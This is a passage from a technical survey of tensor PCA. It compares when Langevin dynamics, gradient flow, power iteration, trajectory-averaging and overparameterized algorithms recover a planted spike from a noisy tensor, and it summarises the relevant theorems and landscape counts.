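The algorithmic threshold is more gradual than the table suggests. Das and Schramm describe the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a family of algorithms with an adjustable degree D. The degree-D algorithm runs in time N^(O(D)) and succeeds, up to logarithmic factors, when λ is above (N/D)^((k−2)/4). Polynomials of degree D in the data provably fail to distinguish a spiked tensor from pure noise when λ is far below this value. For k = 3, halving λ therefore multiplies the required degree by 16, and the degree appears in the exponent of the running time.

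Now take k = 3, N = 10⁶, β = 1 and a start at m₀ = 0.001, and follow the drift equation without its disorder term:

dm/dt = 3λm²(1 − m²) − m.

At λ = 10,000 the signal drift at the start is 0.03, thirty times the entropic drift. The overlap first doubles after 0.017 units of time, half of the escape time. It reaches 0.0086 at t = 0.030 and 0.083 at t = 0.0335, and is close to one shortly after t = 0.034. The disorder drift, typically 0.0017 at the start, is too small to change this trajectory much.

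At λ = 100, the signal drift at the start is 0.0003, less than a third of the entropic drift. The critical overlap is 0.0033, so the equation predicts that the overlap decays towards zero. The disorder drift is larger than either the signal drift or the entropic drift, and is as likely to point away from the spike as towards it.

The random kicks complicate this verdict. They keep the overlap fluctuating by about N^(−1/2) = 0.001, so the critical overlap is only a little over three standard deviations away. Without the noise tensor, the overlap behaves like a particle in a well, and for k = 3 the average time to leave the well is roughly

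2π e^B, with B = N/(54β²λ²).

At λ = 100, B is 1.85 and the wait is about 40 units of time. At λ = 32, B is 18.1 and the wait is about 450 million units. The cold-start scale therefore describes growth with N, and at a particular N the change from fast to hopelessly slow is gradual. If λ grows like N^(1/3), which is 100 at N = 10⁶, B reaches 185 at N = 10¹².

### Recovery from a random start

Ben Arous and colleagues proved that the drift equation gives the right scale for success. Their theorem assumes λ = N^α with α > (k − 2)/2, any fixed β or gradient flow, and a start drawn uniformly from the hemisphere of positive overlap. Then for every ε > 0 there is a time T₀, independent of N, such that for any fixed T > T₀ the overlap stays above 1 − ε from T₀ to T with probability tending to one as N grows. Strong recovery therefore takes a bounded time, whereas the matrix model at constant θ needs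 a time of order log N.

The noise must be Gaussian, with a covariance between two points that depends only on the angle between them. The noise need not have the same order as the signal. Nor does k have to be an integer, because in the theorem −Nλm^k is just a function added to the noise. For k below 2, a large constant λ is enough for Langevin dynamics to achieve weak recovery. The behavior changes at k = 2 because, at overlaps of order N^(−1/2), the second derivative of Nm^k with respect to a coordinate of x grows with N if k is below 2 and tends to zero if k is above 2.

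Bounding the disorder drift takes up most of the proof, because the path depends on the same noise that produces the drift. With high probability, the disorder drift is at most a constant everywhere on the sphere. This bound holds for any path, but it guarantees escape only if λm₀^(k−1) is large, which from a random start means λ well above N^((k−1)/2). For k = 3 and a million dimensions, this threshold is a million instead of a thousand. To prove escape at the lower threshold, Ben Arous and colleagues had to show that the disorder drift stays near its typical size, N^(−1/2), until the signal dominates.

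The proof begins with dynamics driven by the noise alone. Rotation leaves the distributions of the uniform start and the noise unchanged, so at each fixed time the noise gradient points in a uniformly random direction. The probability that its component along v exceeds the typical size by a factor N^δ is at most about e^(−cN^(2δ)) for some constant c > 0. This is small enough to rule out the event, with high probability, at all of polynomially many closely spaced times, and the gradient barely changes between neighbouring times.

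Restoring the signal changes the path, which changes the disorder drift. An expansion in time shows that, apart from small terms, this change is at most a constant times the integral of the signal drift up to that moment. The integral is roughly the overlap the signal has produced so far, so the disorder drift grows no faster than a multiple of m. The signal drift is of order λm^(k−1), which is much larger than m because λm^(k−2) is large from the start. The disorder drift therefore stays smaller than the signal drift, and dm/dt ≥ cλm^(k−1) for a constant c. Solutions of this inequality increase sharply within a time of order 1/(λm₀^(k−2)). Once the overlap is a large multiple of λ^(−1/(k−1)), the signal drift exceeds even the worst-case disorder drift, and the overlap rises to nearly one.

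The same method gives weaker results for less regular starts. Controlling only the first n terms of the expansion proves recovery for

α > (k − 1)/2 − (n − 1)/(2n).

For k = 3 the exponents are 1, 3/4, 2/3 and so on down to 1/2. The case n = 1 covers every start with a positive overlap of order N^(−1/2), including one that an adversary picks after seeing the noise. An earlier version of the paper checked four terms by hand and so needed λ above N^(5/8) for k = 3. The later version used rotational symmetry to lower the exponent from 5/8 towards 1/2.

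### Where the spurious minima lie

Counting stationary points gives a separate route to the same scale. Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues (2017), in *The landscape of the spiked tensor model*, used the Kac-Rice formula to find the exponential growth rate of their expected number at each overlap and height. (They maximise where this account minimises, and their λ is smaller by a factor of √2. The numbers below are converted.)

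For k = 3, the expected number of stationary points near the equator is about e^(0.347N), and nearly all are saddles. The expected number of minima is about e^(0.013N), which is a vanishing fraction of the stationary points but still about e^(13,000) at N = 10⁶.

Away from the equator, a stationary point can exist only where the noise gradient cancels the spike's gradient. At small overlap m, the probability of this is about e^(−Nkλ²m^(2k−2)/2). Stationary points disappear when this probability is too small to be offset by the number that the noise would otherwise produce. This happens at an overlap of order λ^(−1/(k−1)), which is about 0.69/√λ for k = 3 and large λ. The overlap at which the signal overcomes worst-case disorder scales in the same way, since both come from comparing the signal's slope with the largest slope the noise can produce.

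Spurious minima disappear sooner, because the Hessian at a stationary point is itself a shifted spiked matrix, and the signal bends the loss downwards along the spiked direction. Relative to the random part, the strength of this bend is

√(k(k − 1)) λ m^(k−2)(1 − m²).

When it exceeds 1, a BBP transition separates one eigenvalue from the bulk, and the most numerous minima become saddles with a downward direction towards the spike. Deeper or atypical minima remain minima for slightly longer. On the side of the equator facing the spike, the expected number of spurious minima is exponentially small beyond an overlap of order λ^(−1/(k−2)), which is about 0.6/λ for k = 3 and large λ.

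At λ = 100 the spurious minima on this side therefore lie below an overlap of 0.006, and saddles extend to about 0.07. There are no more critical points until the good minimum, at an overlap of about 0.99998. A random start in a million dimensions has an overlap of about 0.001, well inside the band of minima. At λ = 10,000 the band would end at 0.00006, and a typical random start would be outside it. Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues noted that requiring the start to lie outside the band again gives λ of order N^((k−2)/2), though they call the argument heuristic. Their theorems hold for a fixed λ as N grows, whereas here λ grows too, and the number of minima does not determine where gradient descent goes.

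These counts are averages, so they reliably show where minima are absent, but a large average doesn't mean that a typical landscape has many minima. *Complex energy landscapes in spiked-tensor and simple glassy models* (Ros, Ben Arous and colleagues, 2018) calculates the typical number with a non-rigorous, replica-based version of the Kac-Rice formula. The two numbers differ once there is a signal, but the band around the equator remains.

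Ros and colleagues find that a stronger signal narrows the band of minima around the equator but does not remove it at any finite λ. The first and second derivatives of m^k vanish at m = 0 when k ≥ 3, so the signal changes neither the position nor the curvature of a stationary point exactly on the equator. The most numerous minima in the band are always the threshold minima of the pure-noise landscape, which lie highest and have almost zero curvature in many directions.

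For k = 3, the good minimum first appears at λ ≈ 1.155 as an isolated minimum with an overlap of 0.71, but it becomes the lowest only at λ ≈ 1.21, where its overlap is about 0.80. Between these values, even an exhaustive search for the lowest point would return a spurious minimum. According to a non-rigorous calculation that Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues cite, maximum likelihood starts to work at the same λ as the best possible estimator, so 1.21 is also the information limit in the table, where recovery by any method begins.

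Ben Arous and colleagues argue that the failure at lower λ happens because the signal is too weak over most of the sphere's area, not because of spurious minima. Their best evidence comes from removing the noise tensor. The landscape then has no spurious minima, but Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature still needs exponential time below the cold-start scale, because the random thermal kicks keep it at the equator.

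This argument does not apply to gradient flow. Without noise or kicks, gradient flow escapes in a time of about N^((k−2)/2)/(k(k − 2)λ), which is only 3.3 units at λ = 100 in the running example. If gradient flow fails below the cold-start scale, the noise must be the cause, probably through the many flat threshold minima.

### The evidence for failure below the cold-start scale

Ben Arous and colleagues conjecture that Langevin dynamics fails from a uniformly random start when λ is far below N^((k−2)/2), but nobody has proved it. They prove a result for a starting point drawn from the Gibbs distribution of the noise alone, which weights each point in proportion to e^(−βL₀), and they keep only points with positive overlap. The dynamics runs at the same β, which can be any fixed positive number. If λ = N^α with α < (k − 2)/2, then with probability tending to 1 the process takes at least time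 e^(cN^ε), for some small ε and c, to reach an overlap of 2N^(−1/2+ε).

The proof uses a free-energy barrier. The free energy of a region is minus the logarithm of its equilibrium probability, so the process rarely visits regions of high free energy. Because the noise has no preferred direction, the Gibbs probability of a region under the noise alone, averaged over the noise, equals the region's share of the sphere's area. Overlaps beyond N^(−1/2+ε) therefore have probability at most about e^(−cN^(2ε)). Inside the band, the signal multiplies the weights by at most e^(βNλm^k). Below the cold-start scale, this factor tends to one when ε is small, so the signal is too weak to lower the barrier. A process that starts in equilibrium inside the band must cross the improbable region at its edge to leave, which takes time exponential in the barrier's height.

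This argument depends on the starting distribution. At a small fixed β, a typical Gibbs point has a noise loss of about −βN, while a uniformly random point has one of order √N, positive or negative. The points that make up almost all of the sphere's area have exponentially small total Gibbs probability, so a bound averaged over Gibbs starts could hold even if the process escaped quickly from nearly every uniform start. The two distributions approach each other as β tends to zero, and Ben Arous and colleagues give this as a reason for their conjecture. The theorem also does not cover gradient flow, where β is infinite.

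When λ is a large enough constant, Langevin dynamics weakly recovers the spike in bounded time from some points on the equator with an overlap of order N^(−1/2), because the noise there happens to push hard towards the spike. So not every start on the equator fails, and any proof of the conjecture has to show that a uniform start is almost never one of these points.

Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues, in *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors and failure of cold start* (2022), prove lower bounds on running time for related sampling problems with Gaussian priors. The sampler is slow because it starts away from the bulk of the distribution and can move in too many directions. No second peak can trap it, since the average posterior in their examples has only one. These bounds also concern worst-case starts. As Das and Schramm report, the paper repeats the conjecture for the tensor model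 and leaves the uniform start open.

Das and Schramm showed that Langevin dynamics can reach the algorithmic threshold if the algorithm also averages over its trajectory. This does not contradict the conjecture, which is about local dynamics run on their own at one temperature.

### Power iteration and the geometric-mean rule

Power iteration has no temperature or step size, but it meets the same obstacle. In the running example with λ = 100, one step from m = 0.001 gives a signal component √k λm^(k−1) of 0.00017. The noise contributes about 0.001 in a random direction, so the new estimate is as uninformative as the old one. With λ = 10,000, the AMP recursion gives overlaps of about 0.017 after one step and 0.98 after two.

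Montanari and Richard predicted that power iteration and AMP both need λ of order N^((k−2)/2) from a random start, but they proved success only for λ of order N^((k−1)/2). Das and Schramm report that Huang and colleagues in 2022 and Wu and Zhou in 2024 proved that power iteration succeeds from a random start at the predicted scale. With a warm start, a much smaller λ is enough. At the algorithmic threshold, an overlap of order N^(−1/4) satisfies the escape condition, and power iteration works at and above this threshold when tensor unfolding supplies the first estimate. In a million dimensions, N^(−1/4) is about 0.03, roughly thirty times the overlap of a typical random start.

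The three scales in the table are related in a curious way. Chen, Sheehan and Zadik (2025), in *On the Low-Temperature MCMC Threshold*, point out that the algorithmic threshold is the geometric mean of the other two:

√(1 × N^((k−2)/2)) = N^((k−2)/4).

In the example, the geometric mean of 1 and 1,000 is about 32. For the tensor model, the rule depends on the conjecture, because only success above the cold-start scale has been proved.

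Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a model where they could prove more. In sparse tensor PCA the spike has s equal non-zero entries, with s much smaller than N, and all other entries are zero. The algorithm is a Metropolis chain, which proposes moving one non-zero entry at a time and accepts or rejects the move at random according to the change in loss. In the notation of this model, where λ multiplies a spike of length 1 and the noise entries have variance 1, the scales are as follows for s up to about √N, ignoring logarithms:

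- information limit: s^(1/2);
- threshold for fast algorithms: s^(k/2);
- threshold for low-temperature local chains: s^(k−1/2).

The middle value is again the geometric mean. This rule also holds for larger s, where the last two formulas change, and for k = 2, although the ordinary spiked matrix has no gap between its thresholds. Chen and colleagues prove that the Metropolis chain finds the spike above the last threshold. They also prove that below it, when the spike is sparse enough, every local reversible chain with the corresponding low-temperature equilibrium needs more than polynomial time. The threshold for fast algorithms still depends on the assumption that another planted problem is hard.

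The rule has no derivation and does not always hold. In sparse linear regression, where the task is to find which few variables influence an outcome, Chen and colleagues show that low-temperature chains need about as many samples as the best known fast algorithms. When the noise is weak, the information limit is lower than both, so the geometric mean gives the wrong answer.

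## Averaging over the trajectory in the tensor model

For k = 3 and a million dimensions, tensor unfolding recovers the spike at λ of about 32, while the proofs for gradient flow and Langevin dynamics from a random start require λ of about 1,000. Algorithms that average gradients from many points reach the algorithmic threshold, which suggests that gradients contain enough information about the spike and that the dynamics fail to use it. They may fail because a descent uses each gradient once and keeps no record of it except its current position.

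### What an average gradient contains

Let q = ⟨x, y⟩/N be the overlap between two points x and y on the sphere. The noise parts of the loss at x and y have covariance Nq^k. For two random points, q is of order N^(−1/2), or 0.001 in a million dimensions, so for k = 3 the correlation is about 10⁻⁹ between the noise values and about 10⁻⁶ between the noise gradients. The noise in gradients at distant points is therefore nearly independent, and most of it cancels when the gradients are averaged.

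For odd k the signal does not cancel, because its pull towards the spike v is proportional to λm^(k−1). Since k − 1 is even, the pull points towards v in both hemispheres.

Let u be the downhill gradient −∇L averaged over the whole sphere. Das and Schramm show that for odd k and large N

u ≈ λσ²√N v + ζ,

where ζ is a Gaussian vector with variance σ² in each coordinate, and σ² is N times the average of q^(k+1). This average gives σ² ≈ k!! N^(−(k−1)/2), with k!! = k(k − 2)⋯1. The signal part of u has length λσ²√N and the noise part has length σ√N. Rescaled to the sphere, u has an overlap with the spike equal to the ratio of the two,

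m₀ ≈ λσ ≈ √(k!!) λ N^(−(k−1)/4),

as long as this is well below one.

For k = 3, N = 10⁶ and λ = 32, the signal part of the gradient has a length of about 0.1 both at a typical point and in the average. Averaging reduces the length of the noise part from about 1,700 to 1.7.

A start with overlap m₀ escapes the equator if λm₀^(k−2) is at least of order one. Inserting the formula for m₀ gives, up to a constant,

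λm₀^(k−2) ≈ (λN^(−(k−2)/4))^(k−1),

which reaches order one exactly when λ reaches the algorithmic threshold N^((k−2)/4). The table checks this for k = 3, N = 10⁶ and β = 1, where the critical overlap is 1/(3λ) if one leaves out the disorder drift.

| λ | Overlap of u with the spike | Critical overlap | Does u escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.017 | 0.033 | no |
| 14 | 0.024 | 0.024 | borderline |
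| 32 | 0.055 | 0.010 | yes |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.0033 | yes |

### Averaged gradient descent

In *How to iron out rough landscapes and get optimal performances* (2019), Biroli, Cammarota and Ricci-Tersenghi turned this idea into an algorithm. It tracks a centre that starts at the origin, inside the sphere. At each step it draws R random points on the sphere around the centre, averages their gradients and moves the centre downhill along the average. As the centre moves outwards, the points get closer together. When the centre reaches the sphere, the points coincide with it, and from then on the algorithm is ordinary gradient descent.

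Averaging over R points divides the independent part of the noise by √R. A small part is common to the whole sphere and remains however many points one uses, so beyond R of order N^((k−1)/2) extra points bring no gain. Up to that number, the signal needed falls as

N^((k−2)/2) R^(−(k−2)/(2(k−1))).

For k = 3 in a million dimensions, this is 1,000 for a single point, 100 for ten thousand points and 32 for a million. Drawing the points is unnecessary in the tensor model, because the average over infinitely many points has a closed form. For k = 3, the initial direction of this average is the vector with coordinates Σⱼ Yᵢⱼⱼ, a partial trace of the tensor.

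Biroli and colleagues argue that this succeeds using the Kac-Rice count, according to which spurious minima lie only in a band around the equator. They assume that a descent starting beyond this band will not get trapped, and apply this to a simplified version that follows the initial average gradient in a straight line to the sphere and then descends. The line meets the sphere at the overlap m₀ computed above, which gives the threshold N^((k−2)/4). This argument is heuristic, like the similar one for a random start.

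They tested both versions in simulations at k = 3, with N from 30 to 2,000 and infinitely many points in the average. The success rate rises steeply around λ ≈ 0.37 N^(1/4). Over this range of N, N^(1/4) grows by a factor of 2.9 and √N by a factor of 8, so the data are enough to distinguish the two scalings. Extrapolating the fit to a million dimensions gives λ ≈ 12, close to the borderline value of 14 in the table. The agreement may be partly luck, because gradient descent has no entropic drift.

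The simplified version reaches the sphere with a loss near zero, and the full version with a loss of about −1.2N and a larger overlap. Both losses are above that of the threshold minima, about −1.63N for k = 3, and the two versions end with the same accuracy. Runs usually succeeded if λm exceeded about 0.33 when they reached the sphere, although spurious minima disappear only at about 0.60. (The paper gives the 0.60 value as 0.426, in the units of Ben Arous, Mei and colleagues, which makes the difference look smaller.) Biroli and colleagues suggest that runs can succeed below 0.60 because the expected number of minima is only an upper bound on the typical number, and because descent can succeed while spurious minima still exist.

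At moderate size, averaging over a few points per step gives most of the benefit of averaging over infinitely many. With N = 1,000 and λ = 3, the curve fitted to 180 noise samples gives a success rate of about 0.3 for one point per step, 0.8 for eight points and 0.9 for infinitely many. The rate for one point is surprisingly high for a signal so far below √N ≈ 32. One reason may be that the algorithm as written draws a fresh point at every step until it reaches the sphere, so it also averages over time.

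### Averaging one hot trajectory

In two papers of October 2026, Das and Schramm prove that averaging over time can do all the work. The first paper treats a spike whose entries are all ±N^(−1/2), and the second a spike in any direction. For odd k on the sphere, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Start at a uniformly random point and run Langevin dynamics at a very high temperature, keeping a running average of the position.
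2. Rescale the average to length √N.
3. Restart Langevin dynamics from there at a much lower temperature that does not depend on N.

The hot phase relies on what physicists call linear response. At a very small inverse temperature β₀, the equilibrium weight e^(−β₀L) is approximately 1 − β₀L, so the mean position is −β₀ times the average of xL(x) over the sphere. Integration by parts shows that this equals β₀u, up to a factor that tends to one. The long-run average of the position therefore points along the average gradient, although the algorithm never computes an average gradient.

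The proof takes β₀ slightly smaller than order λ⁻¹N^(−(k−1)/2), which is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for k = 3, N = 10⁶ and λ = 32. The mean position is then displaced by only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ from the centre of a sphere of radius 1,000. At any single moment the process is as uninformative as a random point, and only a very long average reveals the displacement.

Two errors determine how hot and how long the first phase has to be. One is the second-order response, which the proof bounds by about β₀²λ²√N. This bound is smaller than the signal part of the mean, β₀λσ²√N, only if β₀ is below σ²/λ, which is the value above. The other is random wandering, which contributes about √(N/T) to the average after a time T. For this to be smaller than the signal part, T must exceed N^(2k−2). Das and Schramm obtain both bounds by comparing the hot process directly with Brownian motion on the sphere, so they do not need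 to know how fast that process reaches equilibrium.

The two phases need different temperatures. In the hot phase the signal drift is negligible, so the process cannot climb towards the spike. It can climb in the second phase because its starting point there already satisfies the escape condition.

The theorem for odd k requires λ ≥ C N^((k−2)/4), where C is a large constant that depends only on k. The algorithm then achieves strong recovery with probability at least 1 − exp(−N^(1/2−o(1))), where o(1) tends to zero. The second phase takes bounded time, and the overlap stays near one for any polynomial time afterwards.

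### Even orders

For even k the loss is the same at x and −x, so gradients at opposite points cancel and u is zero. The signal part of the Hessian does not cancel, because it is proportional to λm^(k−2)vvᵀ and m^(k−2) is never negative for even k. Both groups therefore average the Hessian, and Biroli and colleagues return to gradients after a few steps, once the algorithm has settled on v or −v.

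The averaged Hessian of −L is a spiked matrix. According to the formulas of Das and Schramm, its signal-to-noise ratio in the notation for matrices is

θ ≈ √(k (k−1)!!) λ N^(−(k−2)/4),

which for k = 4 and N = 10⁶ reaches the BBP transition, θ = 1, at λ ≈ 290. At λ = 1,000, θ is about 3.5 and the top eigenvector has an overlap of about 0.96 with the spike. The even case is thus easier than the odd one, because the averaged Hessian alone achieves weak recovery, whereas for odd k the second phase has to amplify a small overlap.

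Das and Schramm extract this matrix from the hot trajectory by averaging xxᵀ. For uniformly random x, this average is the identity matrix. The loss adds β₀ times the averaged Hessian, so the visited points spread slightly farther along the spike. To handle odd and even k with one algorithm, they append a constant 1 to x and average the products of all pairs of coordinates of the longer vector. When k is odd, the top eigenvector of the resulting matrix gives u. When k is even, it gives the top eigenvector of the averaged Hessian.

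### Why the noise does not trap the restart

For odd k, the warm start depends on the noise, so it might lie next to a minimum that the noise created. This dependence does no harm if m₀ already exceeds a multiple of λ^(−1/(k−1)), because above that level the signal drift is stronger than any noise. This condition holds when λ is at least of order N^((k−2)/4 + 1/(4k)). For k = 3 in a million dimensions, that is about 100, so the range of λ from 32 to 100 still needs an explanation.

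In this range, Das and Schramm use the fact that u depends on the noise only through ζ, the part of the noise that is linear in x. For Gaussian noise, the linear part is independent of the rest, so the choice of starting point is independent of the remaining landscape, where the minima are.

They then consider the same second phase run on noise alone, starting from ζ rescaled to the sphere. Because this run does not depend on the spike, v can be treated as a random direction independent of the whole path, and the push of the noise along v stays at about N^(−1/2) throughout. A change of measure, which compares the probabilities of the same path under two processes, carries this estimate over to the real run. The estimate weakens as the signal accumulates along the path, but the proof needs it only until the overlap is large enough for the signal to exceed any noise. Das and Schramm call this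 "reverse planting" because the usual planting trick transfers results in the opposite direction, from the model with a planted signal to the model without one.

### Running time

In the first paper, the process is Glauber dynamics, which repeatedly picks a coordinate and redraws its sign at random, with a bias towards lower loss. It redraws each coordinate once per unit of time on average. The table gives the times that the two papers prove sufficient, omitting factors of N^(o(1)).

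| Process | Hot phase, odd k | Hot phase, version for every k | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langevin dynamics on the sphere | N^(2k−2) | N^(2k) | order 1 |
| Glauber dynamics on signs | N^(2k) | N^(2k+2) | order log N |

For odd k, Das and Schramm convert the time for Glauber dynamics into about N^(3k) elementary operations, whereas spectral methods need about N^k. With k = 3 and N = 1,000, that means 10²⁷ operations instead of 10⁹, so the theorem shows what is possible but doesn't offer a practical method. They believe the difference comes from their analysis, which requires the first phase to be so hot, and they ask whether the true number of operations could match that of spectral methods.

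The constant C leaves a second gap. The sum-of-squares hierarchy succeeds in polynomial time at any fixed fraction of N^((k−2)/4), but nobody has shown that the averaged dynamics do too.

### Is a running average still local?

Das and Schramm describe their algorithm for odd k as fully local. At each moment it uses only the gradient at the current point, and it stores only that point and the running average, which is a single vector. Its warm start, unlike one from tensor unfolding, needs no separate computation on the whole tensor. The version that works for every k stores a matrix, but Das and Schramm suggest replacing the matrix with a single vector that moves slightly towards each visited point, a method known as Oja's flow. They have not analysed that variant.

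Biroli and colleagues call their averaging "global" because their points are spread over the whole sphere. The hot trajectory also spreads over the sphere, and its average approximates the same vector u, which depends on the entire tensor. Although the algorithm uses only local information at each moment, its restart is also nonlocal, because the process jumps from its current position to a distant point computed from its history.

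The theorem shows that, even at the algorithmic threshold, the gradients along one trajectory contain enough information to find the spike, and that storing a single vector is enough to collect this information. It does not settle the conjecture that plain Langevin dynamics fails from a random start.

Lowering the temperature gradually without averaging would keep the process local in both senses. Das and Schramm believe this fails whenever λ is far below N^((k−2)/2). While the temperature is high, the position is almost uncorrelated with the spike, so when the temperature drops, the process is in the same situation as one started at random, which would stay near the equator if the conjecture is true. They have not proved this, and a proof would also settle the conjecture, since a constant temperature is a special case of a schedule. In the model that combines a matrix with a tensor, the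 matrix already pulls the process toward the spike at small overlap, and lowering the temperature gradually has a different effect.

Neither version of the algorithm uses the special form of the tensor loss. Das and Schramm conjecture that the approach also reaches the algorithmic threshold for planted k-XOR, where the task is to recover a hidden string of signs from noisy products of k of them.

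### A matrix in place of a vector

Another way to get past the cold-start scale is to enlarge the algorithm's search space. *Near-Optimal Tensor PCA via Normalized Stochastic Gradient Ascent with Overparameterization* (Ding, Gu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the vector x with an N × N matrix A. For even k, the algorithm maximises ⟨Y, A^(⊗k/2)⟩, which equals the usual objective when A = xxᵀ, and divides by a power of the size of A to keep the updates stable. The final estimate is the top eigenvector of A + Aᵀ.

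The algorithm updates a matrix A, starting from the identity. Its progress depends on the alignment α = vᵀAv/‖A‖, where ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The identity has alignment N^(−1/2), while a matrix xxᵀ built from a random x has alignment of about 1/N, which is a thousand times smaller when N is a million. The signal increases α at a rate proportional to α^(k/2−1), so for k = 4 the alignment grows exponentially from the beginning, as the overlap does in the spiked matrix model.

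This start is closely related to averaging, because the identity is the average of xxᵀ over the sphere. For a symmetric tensor with k = 4, the first gradient has entries 2Σₗ Yᵢⱼₗₗ. This matrix is again a partial trace of Y, and it is proportional to the averaged Hessian up to a multiple of the identity.

The theorem assumes M independent tensors with the same spike, one for each step. Each has signal-to-noise ratio λ, and together they are as informative as one tensor with ratio λ√M. For even k ≥ 4, Ding and colleagues prove recovery when λ√M is above the algorithmic threshold N^((k−2)/4), up to logarithmic factors. The noise need not be Gaussian, but its tails must be at least as light as Gaussian tails, and the algorithm needs λ as an input.

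For odd k ≥ 5, Ding and colleagues first multiply each tensor by a fixed random unit vector along one index, which leaves a tensor of even order k − 1. This weakens the signal by a factor of about √N, so λ√M must be above N^((k−1)/4). For k = 5 this bound is N, compared with N^(3/4) at the algorithmic threshold and N^(3/2) at the cold-start scale. Using a partial trace instead of the random vector restores the algorithmic threshold, but they then class the method as global. They do not cover k = 3.

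They present the result as contradicting a conjecture about gradient methods. It contradicts the general belief that such methods need λ√M to be of order N^((k−2)/2), but not the conjecture of Ben Arous and colleagues, which is about dynamics on the original sphere.

*Mild Over-Parameterization Benefits Asymmetric Tensor PCA* (Ding, Lin and Fang, 2026) extends the method to tensors whose signal is a product of k unit vectors that may differ. The algorithm pairs neighbouring vectors and learns one matrix for each pair, starting from a mixture of the identity and a random product of two vectors. Since the right signs are unknown, it tries all 2^k combinations and picks the best one on fresh data. For even k ≥ 4, with the same kind of noise and one pass through the data, the theorem requires λ√M to exceed N^((k−3)/2) in the worst case, where the vectors in a pair are nearly orthogonal. This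 threshold falls as the paired vectors become more aligned, and reaches N^((k−2)/4) when all the vectors are equal.

At k = 4 both requirements are √N, so alignment helps only from k = 6, where they are N^(3/2) and N. The algorithm stores about N² numbers, and its worst-case rate is close to the best possible for so little memory. Ding and colleagues show this by citing Dudeja and Hsu's lower bound on the product of memory, passes through the data and total signal, which their method meets up to logarithmic factors. The step sizes in the main theorem depend on the unknown alignment between the vectors. A preliminary search can remove the need to know the alignment, but the proof for the search covers only tensors that are individually very noisy, with λ of order N^(−1/2).

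## Langevin dynamics with a matrix and a tensor

A tensor alone is an awkward test for comparing algorithms. Recovery is possible in principle at a constant λ, but every known fast algorithm needs a λ that grows with N. Sarao Mannelli, Biroli and colleagues (2018), in *Marvels and Pitfalls of the Langevin Algorithm in Noisy High-dimensional Inference*, avoid this mismatch by giving the algorithm a noisy matrix as well as a noisy tensor, both built from the same spike v:

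Y₂ = √N v vᵀ + noise of variance Δ₂,

Yₖ = √((k−1)!) √N v^(⊗k) + noise of variance Δₖ.

In the notation of the earlier sections, θ = 1/√Δ₂ and λ = 1/√(kΔₖ), so a smaller variance means a stronger signal. Both variances stay constant as N grows.

At overlap m, the matrix pulls the dynamics towards the spike with strength m/Δ₂ and the tensor with strength m^(k−1)/Δₖ. For k = 3, a million dimensions and both variances equal to 1, the pull at a random start is about 0.001 from the matrix and 0.000001 from the tensor. Yet the tensor adds as much noise to the gradient as the matrix does. Near the equator, the tensor therefore makes the landscape rough and gives almost no guidance, so escape depends on the matrix. The tensor's signal matters only once the overlap is sizeable.

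Sarao Mannelli and colleagues use AMP as their benchmark and report a conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm does better in the combined model.

### Easy, hard and impossible noise levels

The best estimate in squared error is the average of all candidates, weighted by their posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data. Sarao Mannelli and colleagues prove that its error per coordinate tends to 1 − m*, where m* is the value of m that maximises

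Φ(m) = ½ log(1 − m) + m/2 + m²/(4Δ₂) + mᵏ/(2kΔₖ).

The same m* is the overlap with the spike of a single candidate drawn from the posterior. AMP climbs towards a maximum of Φ, though not always the highest one. Its state evolution is

m′ = 1 − 1/(1 + m/Δ₂ + m^(k−1)/Δₖ).

When m is tiny, each step multiplies it by about 1/Δ₂. AMP therefore leaves the equator when Δ₂ is below 1, whatever the tensor noise. This is the BBP transition of the matrix alone, θ = 1. For k = 3 the noise levels fall into three regions:

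- **Easy:** Δ₂ is below 1, and AMP reaches m*.
- **Hard:** Δ₂ is above 1 and Δ₃ is small enough for m* to be positive, but AMP stays at zero overlap.
- **Impossible:** Δ₂ is above 1 and Δ₃ is too large, so m* is zero and no method can recover the spike.

The border between hard and impossible follows from Φ. It lies at Δ₃ = 1 when Δ₂ = 1 and at about Δ₃ = 0.46 when Δ₂ = 1.25. As Δ₂ grows and the matrix becomes useless, the border falls to about Δ₃ = 0.23, which corresponds to the information limit of the tensor alone, λ ≈ 1.21.

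For k ≥ 4, there is also a small region in which AMP finds the spike but with less than the best possible accuracy. For k = 4, this region lies between Δ₂ = 0.89 and Δ₂ = 1.

### Langevin dynamics as a sampler

The loss in this model weights each data set by the inverse of its noise variance, as maximum likelihood requires. Define

Q(s) = s²/(2Δ₂) + sᵏ/(kΔₖ).

At a point whose overlap with the signal is m, the loss is then −N Q(m) plus Gaussian noise. The noise at two points whose overlap with each other is s has covariance N Q(s).

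Langevin dynamics takes the same form as for the spiked matrix, with temperature T = 1/β. At T = 1 its equilibrium distribution is the posterior, so averaging many equilibrium samples gives the best possible, or Bayes-optimal, estimate. But reaching equilibrium can take a time exponential in N, so it is more useful to ask whether the dynamics finds the spike in a time that does not grow with N.

### The CHSCK equations

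For large N, three functions describe the dynamics:

- The overlap m(t) compares the position at time t with the spike.
- The correlation C(t,t′) = ⟨x(t), x(t′)⟩/N compares the positions at two times. It equals 1 if the point has not moved and falls towards zero as the point wanders off.
- The response R(t,t′) measures how far a coordinate has moved at time t, per unit of push, because of a small extra push on it at the earlier time t′.

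Sarao Mannelli and colleagues derive the equations with the cavity method, which adds one coordinate to a large system and works out how the others react. At time s the new coordinate pushes on every other coordinate through the random entries of the data. The others shift slightly, and at a later time t their shifts push back through the same entries. Each random entry thus enters twice, and since the square of a random number is never negative, the reactions add up instead of cancelling. The result for a single coordinate is

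dxᵢ/dt = −μ(t) xᵢ(t) + Q′(m(t)) √N vᵢ + ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) Q″(C(t,s)) xᵢ(s) ds + Ξᵢ(t).

The first term keeps the point on the sphere, and the second pulls it toward the spike. The integral is the delayed reaction of the other coordinates. The last term, Ξᵢ, is a random force that combines thermal noise with a slowly changing force from the noise in the data. The covariance of this slowly changing force between times t and t′ is Q′(C(t,t′)).

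Multiplying this equation by √N vᵢ and averaging over coordinates gives the equation for the overlap:

∂m(t)/∂t = −μ(t) m(t) + Q′(m(t)) + ∫₀ᵗ R(t,s) Q″(C(t,s)) m(s) ds.

Differentiating with respect to an earlier push gives the response, for t > t′:

∂R(t,t′)/∂t = −μ(t) R(t,t′) + ∫ₜ′ᵗ R(t,s) Q″(C(t,s)) R(s,t′) ds.

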